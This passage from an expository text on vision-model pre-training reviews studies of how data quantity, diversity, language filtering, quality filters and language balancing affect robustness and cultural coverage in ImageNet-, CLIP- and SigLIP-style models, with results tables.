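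Networks pre-trained on ImageNet are much more robust to a change of camera than networks trained on iWildCam alone. Ramanujan and colleagues varied one property of ImageNet at a time to find out which is responsible.

| Property of the pre-training data | Change | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | From all of ImageNet to random subsets | Fell steadily; 25,000 images still helped, 5,000 did not |
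| Detail of labels | From 1,000 categories to 232 | Fell slightly |
| Detail of labels | From 37 categories to 17 | Fell noticeably |
| Number of categories, same total images | Up to four times as many | None |
| Variety within categories, same total images | From 4 to 12 subtypes each | None |
| Subject | Animals or objects | Almost none |
| Origin | ImageNet or iNaturalist's plants and animals | Almost none |
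| Origin | Natural photographs or computer-drawn fractals | Much lower with fractals |

The test most relevant to diversity keeps the total number of images fixed. Ramanujan and colleagues ran it with 60,000 images and again with 300,000. In both cases, using more categories or more images per category made no difference to robustness. They conclude that the quantity of data matters most.

Some of the apparent benefit of more images may come from longer training. Every network made 90 passes through its pre-training set, so a network with 25,000 images trained for about a fiftieth as long as one with all of ImageNet. The benefit also seems to stop at some point. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pre-trained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs followed the same curve as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

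The result also seems to conflict with the rule that random subsets stay on one curve, probably because of the fine-tuning. In Fang and colleagues' setting, the model trains only on the subset. On iWildCam, a network is pre-trained on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another, and with only a few pre-training images it learns little from the first that helps with the second. When Ramanujan and colleagues tested CLIP models without fine-tuning, increasing the training set from 10 million to 100 million LAION pairs did not noticeably change their robustness on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch.

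Ramanujan and colleagues' results come mainly from one dataset, iWildCam, so they cannot support a general rule. They chose iWildCam because pre-training makes an unusually large difference to robustness there. On the satellite dataset fMoW, and for most pairs of image styles in the DomainNet benchmark, pre-trained networks were no more robust than networks trained from scratch.

The pattern was different in one DomainNet case that did show a gain, where models learned from infographics and had to recognise sketches. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet categories into 232 removed almost all of the gain, whereas on iWildCam it did little harm. Increasing the number of images from 25,000 to 150,000 made no clear difference, although using all of ImageNet gave much better results. How much detailed labels help can evidently depend on the kind of unfamiliar image.

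The range of diversity was also narrow. Even the smaller sets of categories came from ImageNet and covered many subjects. The fractals were the only images without natural content and the only source that did much worse than ImageNet at equal size.

### Filtering by language

An image can be unfamiliar because of how it looks, as with sketches and odd viewpoints, or because of where its subject is, as with a stove or a place of worship. Many well-known image-text datasets keep only images with English captions, which removes images from some countries far more often than from others.

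Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect at Google DeepMind in *No Filter*. They trained SigLIP models, a variant of CLIP that scores each image-caption pair separately, on three versions of a large web collection: English captions only, captions in all languages, and the same worldwide images with every caption translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

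| Test | English only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

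The English-only model scored higher on standard tests such as ImageNet and COCO but lower on all four tests with worldwide images. For example, it misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. Anyone who chose a dataset by its ImageNet or COCO score would therefore have chosen the one with the poorest coverage.

The first and last columns are the fairest comparison, because both models learned from English text and the category names in these tests are English. The English captions are a smaller subset of the full dataset, so the model trained on them must have seen each image more often. But this repetition is unlikely to explain why that model did better on ImageNet and worse on landmarks.

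On Dollar Street, the gains were larger for poor households. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% of items from the richest group. Training on translated worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

Pouget and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to guess which country a photograph was taken in. With 25 labelled examples per country from GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time using features from the English-only model and 36.5% using features from the model trained on translated data. They propose this test as a measure of cultural diversity. It shows whether a network has kept information about places, which a model doesn't necessarily need to recognise an object such as a stove.

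The conflict between the two groups of tests is partly avoidable. Pouget and colleagues combined English-only and translated worldwide data in several ways without increasing the total amount of training.

| Training | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
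| Five sixths worldwide, then one sixth English | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Five sixths English, then one sixth worldwide | 46.2 | 68.5 |

Mixing in a small share of worldwide data raised landmark accuracy by 2.6 points with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Larger shares raised landmark accuracy further but lowered ImageNet accuracy. Results for Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures also fell between those for their sources, but mixing in worldwide data is a good compromise because the first portion brings much of the benefit.

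### A hundred billion pairs

The simplest way to include rare places and languages is to collect far more data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs without filtering for quality or language, then drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained every SigLIP model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, which meant 100 passes over the smallest subset and one over the full collection. The table gives the average error, in percent, for the largest model, which had about 600 million parameters.

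| Tests | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, mostly Western | 27.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Cultural diversity | 46.7 | 41.8 | 39.5 |
| Image retrieval, seven rarer languages | 86.6 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| Image retrieval, other languages | 53.4 | 43.1 | 41.8 |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference to scores on the standard tests ($p = 0.9$), but improved scores on the cultural ones ($p = 0.002$). A larger random sample contains about the same share of each language. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the collection, so each model trained on about 36 million Telugu examples regardless of dataset size. The smallest subset had about 360,000 different Telugu pairs, each shown 100 times, while the full collection had 36 million, each shown once. The gain for Telugu therefore came from more varied examples, not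 from more training on the language.

The smaller collections already hold plenty of different examples of common subjects but not of rare ones, so a larger dataset can provide diversity that a smaller random sample lacks. Collecting at random is very inefficient for this, though, as it is for rare concepts. Obtaining 10 million different Telugu pairs this way takes about 28 billion pairs in all.

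The cultural average overstates the improvement in recognition because it combines three recognition tests with three tests of guessing where a photograph was taken, and most of the gain came from guessing. For the largest model, error fell by 2.6 to 5.4 points in guessing locations but by only 0.1 to 1.3 points in recognising objects and landmarks, about as much as the 0.7 points on ImageNet. The most striking result that Wang and colleagues report, a rise in accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% on Dollar Street for a smaller model, is also for guessing the location, and the same model became slightly worse at recognising the household items in the photographs.

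The extra data also did not reliably help poor households. The recognition gap between income groups narrowed by about a point for two of the three model sizes and widened slightly for the third. Gaps between world regions narrowed for all three.

### When quality and diversity conflict

Wang and colleagues also tested how quality filters affect coverage. They compared 5 billion random English pairs with 5 billion that OpenAI's CLIP had selected for a good match between caption and image. A third set of the same size came from a filter they had trained on their own raw web data. The table gives errors, in percent, after training on 30 billion examples.

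| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Filter trained on web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, average | 23.2 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Landmarks | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |

The CLIP filter lowered the average error on standard tests by 1.1 points but raised it on the cultural tests by 5.5. Most of the loss was again in guessing locations, though recognition of household items and landmarks also became about two points worse. The other filter improved recognition of household items but made recognition of landmarks much worse. Recognition of landmarks may decline because a filter cannot match a name to a building it has not learned to recognize, so its quality score partly measures how familiar the subject is, and it rejects correct captions for obscure places.

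The conflict between quality and diversity differs from the effect of ordinary repetition, because all three sets were the same size and went through the same number of passes. As training went from 1 billion to 30 billion examples, the CLIP filter's advantage on standard tests shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1, while its disadvantage on the cultural tests grew from 0.8 to 5.5. The changes were not steady, but a short experiment on standard tests would have made the filter look much better than it was.

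Worldwide images were still useful with a different filter, trained on worldwide data. After Pouget and colleagues used it to discard about 60% of their data, the translated worldwide set still beat the English one by 2.2 points on Dollar Street and 2.5 on landmarks, but the difference on GeoDE disappeared.

### Balancing languages

Repeating rare data more often is a much quicker remedy than collecting 100 billion pairs. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of the training data, and Wang and colleagues raised each one's share to 1%. For Bengali, they measured the percentage of images for which their middle-sized model failed to find the right caption.

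| Dataset | Original shares | Rare languages raised to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 90.8 | 76.0 |
| 10 billion pairs | 66.4 | 63.5 |
| 100 billion pairs | 63.8 | 61.5 |

Balancing helped most with the smallest dataset, even though it meant showing the model each of roughly a million Bengali pairs almost 900 times. For that dataset, ten times as much raw data helped more than balancing. But balancing the 10 billion pairs gave about the same result as using 100 billion unbalanced pairs. Balance can therefore replace some of the size if the collection already contains enough different examples of the rare language. Balancing raised the error on ImageNet by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

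Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) extends the first MetaCLIP's method of balancing data by concept to the roughly 60% of the web that is not in English. Its developers built lists of concepts for 329 languages from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary database, then matched each caption against the list for its language. According to the developers' slides, the resulting dataset had 5 billion image-text pairs, about 2 billion of them in English.

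Earlier multilingual models did worse in English than models trained only on English, a problem called the *curse of multilinguality*. *Meta CLIP 2* reports that the problem remained with smaller networks, but that a larger model trained on worldwide data beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8 points on ImageNet. Better coverage is therefore compatible with better scores on a standard test.

The model needed more computation to benefit from the worldwide data. The developers increased the number of training examples by a factor of 2.3. Because two fifths of the pairs were in English, this kept the amount of English training roughly the same while adding the other languages. A developer with a small network and a fixed amount of computation for training still has to choose between accuracy on English-language tests and coverage of the rest of the world.
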